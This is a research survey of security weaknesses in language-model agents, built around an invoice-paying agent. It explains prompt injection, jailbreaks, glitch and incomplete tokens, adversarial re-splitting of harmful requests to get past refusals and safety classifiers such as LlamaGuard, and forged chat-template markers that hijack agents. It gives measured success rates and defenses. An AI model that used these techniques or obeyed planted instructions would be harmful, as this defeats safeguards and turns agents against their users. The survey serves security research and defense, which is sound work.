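# Tokenizer flaws, limited context and adversarial prompts as weaknesses of language-model agents: what the evidence shows

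## What is a language-model agent, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. The model only continues text. The software developer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". A programmer turns the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions that search an inbox, run a command or move money, and letting it call them repeatedly until a job is done.

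The harness is the software around the model. It feeds the model text, runs its tool calls and manages its history. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and puts the written instructions and tool descriptions under "scaffolding", while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is more useful for discussing security, because the same software assembles what the model reads and acts on what it writes. Anthropic also points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the harness together, so a failure may lie in either.

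### The agent loop

Suppose a small firm sets up an agent to pay its suppliers. The developer writes a system prompt, a block of text that opens every conversation and sets out the agent's role and rules. One rule is to pay only suppliers on an approved list. The agent has tools to list unread invoices, open one and make a payment. An employee asks the agent to pay the week's invoices and to check with her before paying any bill above €5,000.

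Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the invoice agent would work the same way:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools, any earlier conversation and the employee's request.
2. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, usually words, parts of words or a few bytes, and replaces each with a whole number.
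3. The model produces new tokens, which the software turns back into text. The text is either a message to the employee or a tool call, such as a request to open the first invoice.
4. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to the prompt. Here the result is the full text of the invoice.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call in it.

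The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the whole history each time, and the prompt keeps growing. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the last one, which lets the servers reuse earlier computation. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own output. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window, so harnesses use compaction, which replaces older history with a summary or drops it.

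All the information the agent has about its job is therefore in one sequence of tokens, with labels marking its parts. In Codex, each item has a role, and the roles in descending order of priority are system, developer, user and assistant. But these labels are also text in the sequence, and they have influence only because the model has learned to give them weight. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace prompt injection to this arrangement, in which trusted prompts and untrusted tool results share a single memory with no privilege barrier between them. In Willison's simplified illustration of a tool call, the weather report that the tool fetches is even labelled as user text. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

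### Where the invoice run can go wrong

The third invoice is for €7,400, so the agent should stop and ask. But the employee's limit is only a sentence in the prompt. Unless the developer has also built a check into the payment tool, the agent will hold the payment only if the model reads the amount correctly, still has the limit in its context, and follows instructions from the right person.

The model first reads the text as numbers that stand for chunks of it, so it never sees the digits as a clerk would. If the tokenizer splits an amount or a supplier's name in a way that was rare in training, the model may mistake it for something else, and the limit may then not seem to apply.

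The next point of failure is what remains in context. By the two-hundredth invoice, the employee's sentence is a few dozen tokens near the start of a very long text. The model may give it less weight than it did on Monday morning, or the harness may have compacted the conversation into a summary that mentions the invoices but omits the limit. Either problem can affect a standing instruction, which is a rule given once and meant to hold for the whole task.

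An agent also has to distinguish between instructions it should obey and those it shouldn't. A supplier could add a line to the invoice, addressed to any software that reads it, claiming that the manager has already approved the payment. The agent can't ignore everything an invoice tells it to do, because the amount, due date and account number are all instructions of a kind, and it needs them to do its job. No filter can settle such cases from the wording alone, because the answer also depends on what the user asked for and who sent the text. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a given address. That sentence is material to report if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Similarly, a request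 for details of a share offering means something different when it comes from a stranger rather than a colleague.

### Who attacks whom

The names for these attacks depend on the position of the attacker.

| Term | Who writes the hostile text | Whose wishes it defeats | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The developer or operator who restricted the model | An employee talks the agent into forging a supplier's invoice |
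| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator who wrote the system prompt | An employee types a fake "new rule" that lets the agent pay an unapproved account |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who controls something the agent reads | The user, and often the operator | A supplier plants a false approval in an invoice |

The first two rows overlap. NIST puts both under "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's main user. In NIST's scheme, a jailbreak is an attempt to get around restrictions on the model's output, while a direct prompt injection adds the attacker's instructions to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. A user who overrides the system prompt to obtain forbidden output has done both.

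OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the term more narrowly, as an attack by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people keep using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. The distinction matters in practice because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to protect an employee whose agent opens a doctored invoice, since paying a bill is not a dangerous request.

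Indirect injection is also called "agent hijacking", the term that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) prefers in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It is the attack most particular to agents, because a third party has nowhere to put instructions for a chatbot that reads only what its user types.

### What the attacker can reach

An attack that works on a researcher's own machine may be useless to a dishonest supplier who lacks the same access, so readers need to know what access an attack required to interpret its result.

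An attacker has the most power with white-box access, which means having the model's weights, the numbers set in training that fully determine its behaviour. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An attacker who has them can calculate how each small change to the input shifts the output, and can use a program to search for text that produces the desired result. Of the 37 papers on prompt injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, nine assumed white-box access and 28 did not.

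Somebody who runs the model can also feed it raw tokens, including sequences that the tokenizer would never produce from ordinary text. Some servers accept token numbers directly, so their users can do the same without having the weights. Most commercial services don't accept token numbers. Bolin explains that the usual interface takes text and hides the tokenization. Through that interface, an attack that relies on a strange token sequence works only if some typed text produces that sequence.

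Ordinary chat access is weaker, but the attacker can still send a message, read the answer and adjust. NIST notes that this access varies, since some services also return the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which can guide an attacker's search much better than a refusal alone.

The supplier has the least access. He controls one document, cannot see the system prompt or the employee's request, and may never see a reply. But Wang and colleagues observe that agents leak information through logs, stored memories and the effects of their actions, and the supplier can see whether the money arrives. He could also test the attack on his own model and send the invoice only once it works there, which helps to the extent that attacks transfer from one model to another.

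Experiments seldom put attackers in such a weak position. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which each attacker controlled a fixed part of one email, file or web page. That limited control is realistic, but the contestants could also read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

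### How to count successes

Researchers summarise an attack's strength as its attack success rate (ASR), which the competition defined as the share of all attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes another common practice of counting a request as broken if any one of several attempts succeeds. The two methods can give very different results for the same model. Against the most robust model in the competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

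A simple formula connects the two when every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, the "ASR at k", is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the supplier's planted line works 2% of the time and he sends 50 invoices, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A low success rate per attempt therefore gives a firm little protection when attackers can retry for free.

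The assumptions behind the formula often fail. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of five malicious tasks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% after 25 attempts at each task. If every task had a p of 0.57, the formula would predict almost 100%. The actual figure was probably lower because the tasks differed in difficulty, and repetition helps little on a task that almost never works. For example, if one request always succeeds and another never does, the average is 50% after one try and still 50% after a thousand. When attempts are independent, using an average p in the formula can overstate the effect of repetition but can't understate it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore gives each request its own p. An attacker who learns from each refusal also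 breaks the independence assumption, and the formula may then underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

An ASR also depends on how success is judged, and it means very little when quoted without its grader and number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to three small open-weight models. The attack succeeded 96% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate was 2.7% under a stricter test, in which another language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they examined had merely translated the request back into English.

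### Accident and exploit

Agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. A model's output varies from run to run, and small error rates add up over a long job. If an agent respects the spending limit on 99% of oversized invoices and its errors are independent, it will handle 100 of them without an error in only about 37% of runs. Anthropic's guide recommends measuring this consistency separately, as the probability that all k trials succeed.

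To tell whether hostile text caused an agent's behaviour, an experimenter needs a control run without that text. *LongPIBench* (2026), a test of injections in long documents, includes such a control. In its paper-review task, one model met the attacker's goal in 3% of cases without an injection, which reflects its ordinary behaviour, and in every case with each of six styles of injected prompt. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a cleaner contrast for an agent running on GPT-4o mini, an older small model. The agent never took the unwanted action without an injection, but did so in 12 of 20 trials when the result of its first tool call contained one. Twenty trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the zero baseline leaves little doubt that the injection caused the action.

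Even a failure with a large effect is a security problem only if an attacker can exploit it, which means causing it on purpose, with the access he really has, and gaining from it. If the agent misreads €7,400 as €740 because the tokenizer splits the number oddly, the firm has a bug, but the underpaid supplier has no reason to cause it. It becomes an exploit if he finds a way of writing the amount that gets past the limit and still gets him paid in full. Similarly, a summary that drops the limit is an accident until a supplier learns that a long enough invoice forces the harness to summarise, and times his large bill to follow.

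Planted instructions meet the test most easily, because the attacker chooses the words and can also choose when they take effect. Chang and colleagues describe an invoice with a hidden instruction to forward it to an outside address, but only if the user asks the agent to pay it. A firm that tested its agent only by asking for summaries would see nothing wrong.

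## How do tokenizers create inputs that a model misreads?

A tokenizer has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Most developers build that list with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method borrowed from data compression. BPE starts with single characters or bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund, 2023) describes this process as greedy, meaning that each step takes the merge that joins the most tokens in the sample.

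### Five merges on a tiny sample

Suppose the sample is fifteen words from a firm's payment records: "paid" six times, "said" three times, "pail" twice, and a supplier's code, "qx7", four times. The developer allows five merges.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + i | 11 | ai |
| 2 | ai + d | 9 | aid |
| 3 | p + aid | 6 | paid |
| 4 | q + x (tied with x + 7) | 4 | qx |
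| 5 | qx + 7 | 4 | qx7 |

To tokenize a word that was not in the sample, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the same order. "Unpaid" starts as u, n, p, a, i, d. The first merge gives u, n, p, ai, d; the second gives u, n, p, aid; and the third gives u, n, paid. The last two merges don't apply, so the word becomes three tokens. This split is the word's canonical tokenization, the one the tokenizer normally produces. Other splits, such as six single letters, spell the same word but give the model a different sequence of numbers.

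The five merges gave one supplier's code its own token but ran out before producing one for the ordinary word "said". The fragment "qx" also stays in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer will hardly ever use it because it occurs in the sample only as part of "qx7".

### How a token misses its training

A language model represents each token with an embedding, which is a row of numbers, and its last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary when it chooses what to write next. Developers therefore have to settle the vocabulary before they train the model, and any token they add later starts with an untrained embedding. Land and Bartolo (2024) note in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers usually train the tokenizer on a separate, smaller dataset, which ideally resembles the model's training data but may not.

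Suppose the developers remove the payment records from the model's training text. The code "qx7" still has its token, and that token still has a row, which starts out as small random numbers. In models with separate tables for input and output, training corrects an input row only when its token occurs in the text, so this row gets no corrections and contains nothing the model has learned about "qx7". Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If each step multiplies the row by 1 − d, then after n steps it is (1 − d)^n times its original size, which is close to zero after a long training run.

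When a user types the code, the tokenizer turns it into a glitch token, which is a token that appeared rarely or never in the model's training. If the code had no token of its own, the tokenizer would split it into q, x and 7, which would cause less trouble because those tokens appeared often in training.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found tokens that models misread by accident, while clustering the embeddings of GPT tokens and looking up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same few strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

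They then prompted a GPT-3 model to repeat all 50,257 tokens. It failed on a few thousand, and a second round with ChatGPT cut the list to 374. About 241 of these were "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT returned as "website". The other 133 or so were "truly weird". Responses to them included claims that the model could not hear the user, different words, spelled-out nonsense and insults.

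Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokenizer was built from a broad scrape of the web, including shop databases, Reddit threads and gaming logs, while the model was trained on more carefully chosen text. ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed by 14 February 2023, but GPT-4 had similar trouble. Willison reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read that string as "jndl" or "JDL". The token may come from the name of a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum for counting.

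### How many glitch tokens are there?

Land and Bartolo replaced this investigation with a three-step procedure. They first analyse the tokenizer by turning each token into text and tokenizing that text again. They set aside any token that does not come back, because no typed text can produce it, and any token that contains only part of a character.

The second step ranks the remaining tokens by the model's weights. Where the input table is separate, a very short row (one whose numbers are all near zero) is suspicious. Some models use a single table for input and output, and there Land and Bartolo use a different sign. Training keeps pushing down the scores of tokens that are never the right answer, which turns their rows in a common direction. So they average the rows of tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and compute for each token's row E the cosine distance

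1 − (E · u) / (‖E‖ ‖u‖).

A small distance means that the token's row points in a similar direction to the rows of unused tokens. In the third step, they prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1%. On OLMo, an open model whose training data they could inspect, the rankings closely followed how often each token had occurred in training. Checking OLMo's whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, compared with 175 from the top 2% alone.

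| Model | Origin of its tokenizer | Vocabulary | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training dataset | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | Built for GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's, extended | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4's, extended | 151,646 | 2,450 |

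The first four rows are close to a natural experiment. GPT-NeoX and OLMo have almost the same vocabulary, but OLMo was trained on different text and has about eighteen times as many confirmed glitch tokens. GPT-J has three times as many as GPT-2 XL, probably for the same reason. SolidGoldMagikarp is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, the model for which the tokenizer they share was made. This fits a later finding. The LessWrong post *Glitch Token Catalog* traced nearly all the unexplained GPT-2 strings to sources in a recreation of GPT-2's training data, where most of the strings were present but rare.

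Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a vocabulary, but the 2B model had 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens and the 7B model had 800, so data mismatch isn't the only cause. A single file can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, to one document that demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be.

Developers also reuse these vocabularies in new models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the open-weight gpt-oss models use an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer, with 201,088 tokens. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found that about 936 of these tokens have unusually short embedding rows. A commenter on the post objected that many things affect a row's length, so these are best treated as tokens the model might misread.

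The most recent broad measurement, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), tested every token in ten open-weight models and found that between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary was faulty, far above Land and Bartolo's typical range of 0.1% to 1%. Most of the gap comes from the definition. *GlitchPatch* counts a token as faulty if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, fails at least one of these tests on 11.9% of tokens, but fails to repeat 6.8% exactly. Many of the tokens it fails to repeat are probably fragments like "bsite" that it completes into a real word. The higher figures are a fair measure of how often tokens are misread, but they don't reliably show how many were undertrained.

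There is little evidence about the newest closed models. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 responds to a short phrase of ordinary words that seems to refer to missing text by writing that text itself. Tang and colleagues cite this report as a current example of a glitch token, but it describes a different problem. Hruss thinks the model treats the prompt as unfinished and completes it, which would make this a fault in how the model separates its own role from the user's.

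### Tokens that contain half a character

Even a token that the model has seen often can cause errors. Computers usually store text in the UTF-8 encoding, which uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese characters. Many tokenizers run BPE directly on these bytes and merge those that often appear together, even across the boundary between two characters. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting pieces incomplete tokens. The researchers counted 1,224 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary and 2,956 in Command-R's.

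An incomplete token makes sense only next to a token that supplies the missing bytes. Jang and colleagues suspected that pairing it with an unfamiliar token would confuse the model, so they built "improbable bigrams", which are pairs of incomplete tokens that fit together but almost never appear together in real text. In one pair, the first token holds two bytes of a Hindi letter, and the second holds that letter's last byte followed by a Chinese character. They kept only pairs that the tokenizer produces from typed text, so anyone could enter them in a chat window.

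They also left out the less-trained half of each vocabulary, to avoid just rediscovering glitch tokens. Each model got four prompts per phrase, such as a request to repeat it or to print it from a short Python list. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model got it wrong all four times. The first comparison used pairs of complete tokens with about the same amount of training. The second used the same improbable phrases, but split at character boundaries.

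| Model | Improbable bigrams | Pairs of complete tokens | Same phrases, split by character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the most informative because the text is identical and only the split differs. With the new split, nearly all the failures in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo disappeared, even though the tokenizer never produces that split and it has more tokens to remember. If the strangeness of mixing Hindi and Chinese had caused the failures, they would have been just as common with the new split.

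Command-R did slightly worse with the new split. Most of its test phrases combined Hebrew and Korean, so Jang and colleagues tried 38 such phrases on Llama 3.1, where the new split reduced failures from 32 to 20. They concluded that the language pair doesn't explain Command-R's result. But 20 failures is 53%, far above Llama's usual 5%, so the combination is probably hard even with the new split. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates may be different in current models.

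### Can an attacker steer an agent this way?

To steer an agent, an attacker has to control what the model reads in place of the real text, and nobody in these experiments had that control. ChatGPT reliably turned SolidGoldMagikarp into "distribute" for a while, but Rumbelow and Watkins did not choose that word, and such misreadings don't last. Another token came back as "Followers" at first and as "406" a couple of weeks later. In principle, a dishonest supplier could look for a company name that a firm's model misreads as the name of an approved supplier, but he would have to find it by trial and error, and an update to the model could remove the misreading.

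Making the agent fail is much easier. Jang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a troublemaker could choose a username that a moderating agent can't repeat, so that the agent can't act against the account. Similarly, the supplier could choose a company name that the agent can't copy correctly into a search of the firm's fraud records. If the harness treats an empty search result as a clean record, the payment goes through, but if it requires a match with the approved list, his invoice is blocked.

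Accidental failures of this kind are likely in ordinary work with names and code. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 faulty tokens from each of five models and put them into realistic tasks. The models correctly copied a sentence containing the token 39.5% of the time, and gave a relevant answer about a product or other entity with the token in its name 43.7% of the time. One model answered a question about "fortawesome", a library of icons, by describing a game of building forts. Adding a space to the name fixed the error. Such tokens are uncommon in general text. They appeared in 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks, though the share was 7.6% in the programming benchmark.

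Glitch tokens can also make a model less likely to refuse. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and got unsafe answers 23.4% of the time. The rate fell to 6.1% when they split the glitch tokens in the same text into well-trained ones, so the glitch tokens caused most of the unsafe answers. An earlier paper from the same group, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), reports that the effect carries over between model families. In these attacks, however, the plain-language request determines what the model produces, and the token only makes the model more likely to comply.

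One tokenizer defect might give an attacker more control. The program that builds a vocabulary may include only the bytes that occur in its sample, and *TokEval* (2026) found that three of its own test tokenizers lacked some bytes for this reason. StarCoder2's vocabulary also lacks a byte, and Land and Bartolo found that its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker. Ordinary text can therefore produce a control token that only the developer should be able to place. They reported this as a defect in the vocabulary, and what an attacker could do with it is unknown.

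Each vocabulary has its own misread strings, so an attacker can also identify the model behind a service by checking which strings it can't repeat. Land and Bartolo did this with Mistral's "medium" model, which was available only as a service. It misread the strings that Llama 2 misreads, which supported a rumour that Mistral had built it from Llama 2. If the identified model's weights are public, the attacker can prepare the rest of the attack on a copy.

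### Cleaning up the vocabulary

A vocabulary is easiest to fix before training. Land and Bartolo recommend building it from text that resembles the model's training data, processing both the same way, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run. They also suggest limiting how much a single document can contribute to a merge. Jang and colleagues propose banning merges that cross character boundaries, or removing incomplete tokens before training. Neither change seems difficult, but *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that developers still seldom look for under-trained tokens.

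A model already in service is harder to repair. Deleting the merge that creates a faulty token makes the tokenizer split the string into smaller pieces, but this can create new faults. When Tang and colleagues tried it, they repaired 37% of the faulty tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but the total number of faulty tokens rose in both models because good tokens are often built from faulty ones. In Qwen, the fragment "rastructure" is faulty, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which the model handles well. Deleting the merge split "Infrastructure" into three pieces that the model then misread.

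Their own method, GlitchPatch, searches in advance for the best alternative split of each faulty token and stores the results in a table, without changing the merges. When a prompt contains one of those tokens, the software substitutes the better split before the model receives it. This repaired 85% of faulty tokens on average and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. Good tokens keep their usual numbers, so the method can't break them in the same way. About 5% of the faulty tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no other split. The provider also has to rebuild the table whenever the model changes, and a firm that rents a model through a text interface can't install the patch itself.

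The 85% figure also comes from the method's developers, and repair rates in this field have often been lower when others measured them. Fan, Li and Li (2026) reported a repair rate of 86.9% for GlitchCleaner, which adds a small trained component to the model, but Tang and colleagues measured 70.7%. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) reported 50.1% for the older GlitchProber, which adjusts the model's internal activity, but Tang and colleagues measured 24.6%. The models and tests differed, which may explain much of the gap.

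Developers could also drop the learned vocabulary and let the model read bytes directly. A byte has only 256 possible values, so there are no long, rare tokens to go untrained. But a typical token covers about four bytes, so the model needs roughly four times as many steps to write the same text, and each step can introduce an error. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes the conversion of a 27-billion-parameter model to bytes. In one early test on 198 hard science questions, the converted model ran out of space before answering 34 of them, while the original gave an answer to every question. In about half of those 34 cases, the model repeated a few characters until it reached the limit. The developers added some randomness to the choice of each byte, which lets the model break out of such loops.

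## Can tokenizer quirks be used to defeat a model's safeguards?

Glitch tokens make a model misread text. Splitting a harmful request into tokens in an unusual way can instead leave the model able to understand the request, but without its safety training reliably making it refuse. The characters stay the same, so a person checking the prompt would see the same request.

### Splitting a harmful request

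A string's canonical split is usually only one of many that the vocabulary allows. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, use the example of "cat" with the space before it, which they write as "_cat". The four characters have three gaps between them, and a split either cuts each gap or leaves it whole. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 splits if the vocabulary contains every piece:

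- _cat
- _ca + t
- _c + at
- _c + a + t
- _ + cat
- _ + ca + t
- _ + c + at
- _ + c + a + t

A string of n characters can be split into tokens in up to 2^(n − 1) ways, so a 60-character request could have more than 500 quadrillion splits. The real number is lower because the vocabulary lacks most of the longer pieces, but it still grows exponentially with length.

Models train on canonical splits but also understand many others. Geh and colleagues tested three small open-weight models (Llama 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 7B) on 15 multiple-choice questions. They measured a split's distance from the canonical one by counting the new tokens it needed, and sampled 128 splits at each distance. Accuracy declined gradually as the distance grew. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance on randomly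 split text. Both experiments were mainly in English, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this tolerance varies by language.

Geh and colleagues think refusals are more fragile than understanding because less training supports them. Pre-training covers so much text that models learn to link a word's meaning to many of its possible pieces. Safety training comes later, uses far less data and covers only the canonical split, so refusals may not carry over to other splits. When the researchers sampled random splits of a single request for malware to attack a bank, the canonical split tended to produce the least useful answers. Llama 3's answers became more useful as the splits moved further from the canonical one and then less useful, probably because the model was losing the meaning of the request.

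Random sampling is slow, so they wrote a search program, AdvTok. It makes small changes to how a harmful request is split into tokens, keeps the change that makes the model most likely to start a compliant answer, and repeats. They ran it on 665 harmful requests from AdvBench (520), Malicious (100) and Masterkey (45). An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, scored 32 answers per attack from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were relevant to the request.

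"Adversarial Tokenization" compares AdvTok, which splits a request into different tokens without changing its text, with three attacks that do change the text. GCG adds a machine-optimised ending, AutoDAN adds text before and after the request, and FFA puts the request inside a fixed deceptive story. AdvTok can also re-split the request within any of these attacks.

| Model | Requests | Canonical split | AdvTok | Best of the other three | AdvTok plus one of them |
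|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | AdvBench | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 | Malicious | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 | Masterkey | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 | AdvBench | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 | Malicious | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 | Masterkey | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| OLMo 2 | AdvBench | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 | Malicious | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
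| OLMo 2 | Masterkey | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

AdvTok beat the canonical split in every row, but it was the strongest attack only on Llama 3. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training had included the better-known jailbreaks, which would also explain why adding the text of those jailbreaks to AdvTok made it weaker. On Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, AdvTok was more useful combined with AutoDAN than on its own. The effect is smaller on a stricter measure, the share of answers to which a judge model gave its highest harmfulness rating. On AdvBench, that share rose from 1% to 24% for Llama 3, from 0.6% to 6% for Gemma 2 and from 0.3% to 11% for OLMo 2.

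Many services also run a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests. Geh and colleagues fed two of these classifiers the splits they had already found for the chat models. LlamaGuard missed 3% of AdvBench requests in canonical form and 16% after re-splitting. For ShieldGemma, the figures were 53% and 63%. A filter and the model behind it may also split the same text differently, and Schulz, Yeung and Evans showed in *TokenBreak* (2025) that attackers can use this to get past the filter.

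### Who controls the split

AdvTok works only if the attacker can send the model raw tokens, which a text-only interface prevents. Its search also requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Geh and colleagues accept that both requirements limit the attack on closed models.

Someone who has a model's weights can send it raw token IDs but gains little from doing so, since they can also train the refusals out of the model. The risk is more serious when a company hosts an open-weight model for the public and accepts token IDs as input, because users could then get around refusals they have no other way to remove.

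A dishonest supplier can't attack an agent with raw tokens, because the agent receives his invoice as text. Geh and colleagues tested a form of prompt injection in which they took a harmless request and added an instruction to print an offensive sentence. Across 440 combinations of request, instruction and sentence, splitting the instruction into different tokens consistently made the models more likely to follow it. But the models had no tools, and the attacker could insert raw tokens after the user's text, which few third parties can do.

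A server that accepts token numbers can protect itself by turning them back into text and tokenizing that text again. Geh and colleagues warn that this can lose information, because different tokens may stand for the same text, as 8,381 pairs do in Gemma 2. The server might change the tokens of an honest customer who needed them exactly as sent. Retokenizing would still remove the attacker's split, because the tokenizer splits any given string in only one way.

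Developers can also train the model to tolerate unusual splits. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) trained models from three families to respond consistently to different splits of the same prompt. The models resisted adversarial splits better but lost some accuracy on benchmarks, and whether they also resisted other attacks depended on the training method. Wolf and colleagues prove that varying only the prompt's split, as they did, leaves the best possible solution unchanged, whereas varying the answer's split adds randomness that the model can't learn to predict. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) also reports substantial gains from training on randomly varied splits.

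### Imitating the markers between turns

An attacker who supplies a document can choose only its characters, not its tokens, but some strings of characters have a special meaning. A harness uses special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for this purpose, to mark where each message starts and who sent it. The model's chat template sets the rules for placing them. Open-weight models have public templates, so the attacker can type a marker's characters into the document and follow them with an instruction. If this works, the model treats the instruction as a new message from the user or developer.

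*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured this on agents with two benchmarks. InjecAgent gives an agent a tool result containing a planted instruction and checks whether the agent calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo has the agent carry out whole tasks with simulated tools, such as a bank account or a workplace chat. Across six open-weight models, wrapping the instruction in the model's own template raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent and from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo. Adding an invented conversation that made the request seem approved raised the InjecAgent figure to 52%. Results varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, the template raised the ASR from 0% to 57% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2.

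A forged marker can reach the model in two forms. Some servers turn the typed characters into the reserved token, which makes the forgery identical to a real marker. Others split them into ordinary tokens, so the model receives text that only looks like a marker. Zhan and colleagues compared the two forms on 400 InjecAgent cases per model, using the same characters in both. They also tested the instruction with role labels written in plain words.

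| Model | Marker as reserved token | Same marker as ordinary tokens | Plain-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 40% | 52% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 85% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 75% | 20% |

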